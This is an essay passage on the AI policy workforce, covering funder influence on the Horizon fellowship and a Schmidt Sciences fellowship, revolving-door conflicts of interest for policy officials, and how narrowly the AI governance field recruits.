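In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies, funded largely by Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would push lawmakers to focus on speculative dangers and to adopt rules, such as licences, that would favour the leading developers.

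Horizon replied that its funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work, and that fellows take instructions from the office that hosts them. This answers the charge that a donor dictates policy, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about selection. A foundation that cares about catastrophic risk can fund a programme that attracts people who already share its worries, and then it has no need to instruct them. Congress could weaken that influence by paying for more technology staff itself. Until it does, an office that refuses outside fellows may end up relying on company lobbyists, whose interest in the policy is easier to see but at least as large.

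Ding's fellowship is a useful test of how much funders influence researchers' conclusions. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also co-wrote the proposal to deter rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Ding studies how rivals cooperate on safety and doubts that the first to invent a technology gains most from it, so his work does little to promote his funder's plan. But the programme chooses which problems it supports. Ding's work falls under its "Hard Problem #8", on geopolitical competition and cooperation, and a scholar with an equally good question that is not on the list has to find funding elsewhere.

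Conflicts of interest can also arise later in a career. A policy official who negotiates access to a developer's models may hope to work for that developer next, at several times the salary. Disclosure helps readers judge published work but does little for a private negotiation. There, it is more effective to bar officials from matters involving a company they are talking to about a job, or to require a waiting period before they can join it. However, a long waiting period may deter applicants to institutes that already struggle to hire.

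Recruitment is narrow partly because it so often depends on living in London, Oxford or Washington and on knowing someone. Most players in the Intelligence Rising games joined through word of mouth, and Zwetsloot's bootcamp recruited from a similar group. Organisers can fairly answer that a small field had to begin with the people who turned up, and that paid fellowships are open to more people than unpaid internships. Programmes that wanted wider recruitment could judge applicants by an anonymised work sample, such as a two-page comment on a real rule. They could also advertise to prosecutors, trade lawyers and customs officers, since an officer who has spent ten years looking for mislabelled cargo in Penang probably knows more about how chips reach Shenzhen than most people who write about it.
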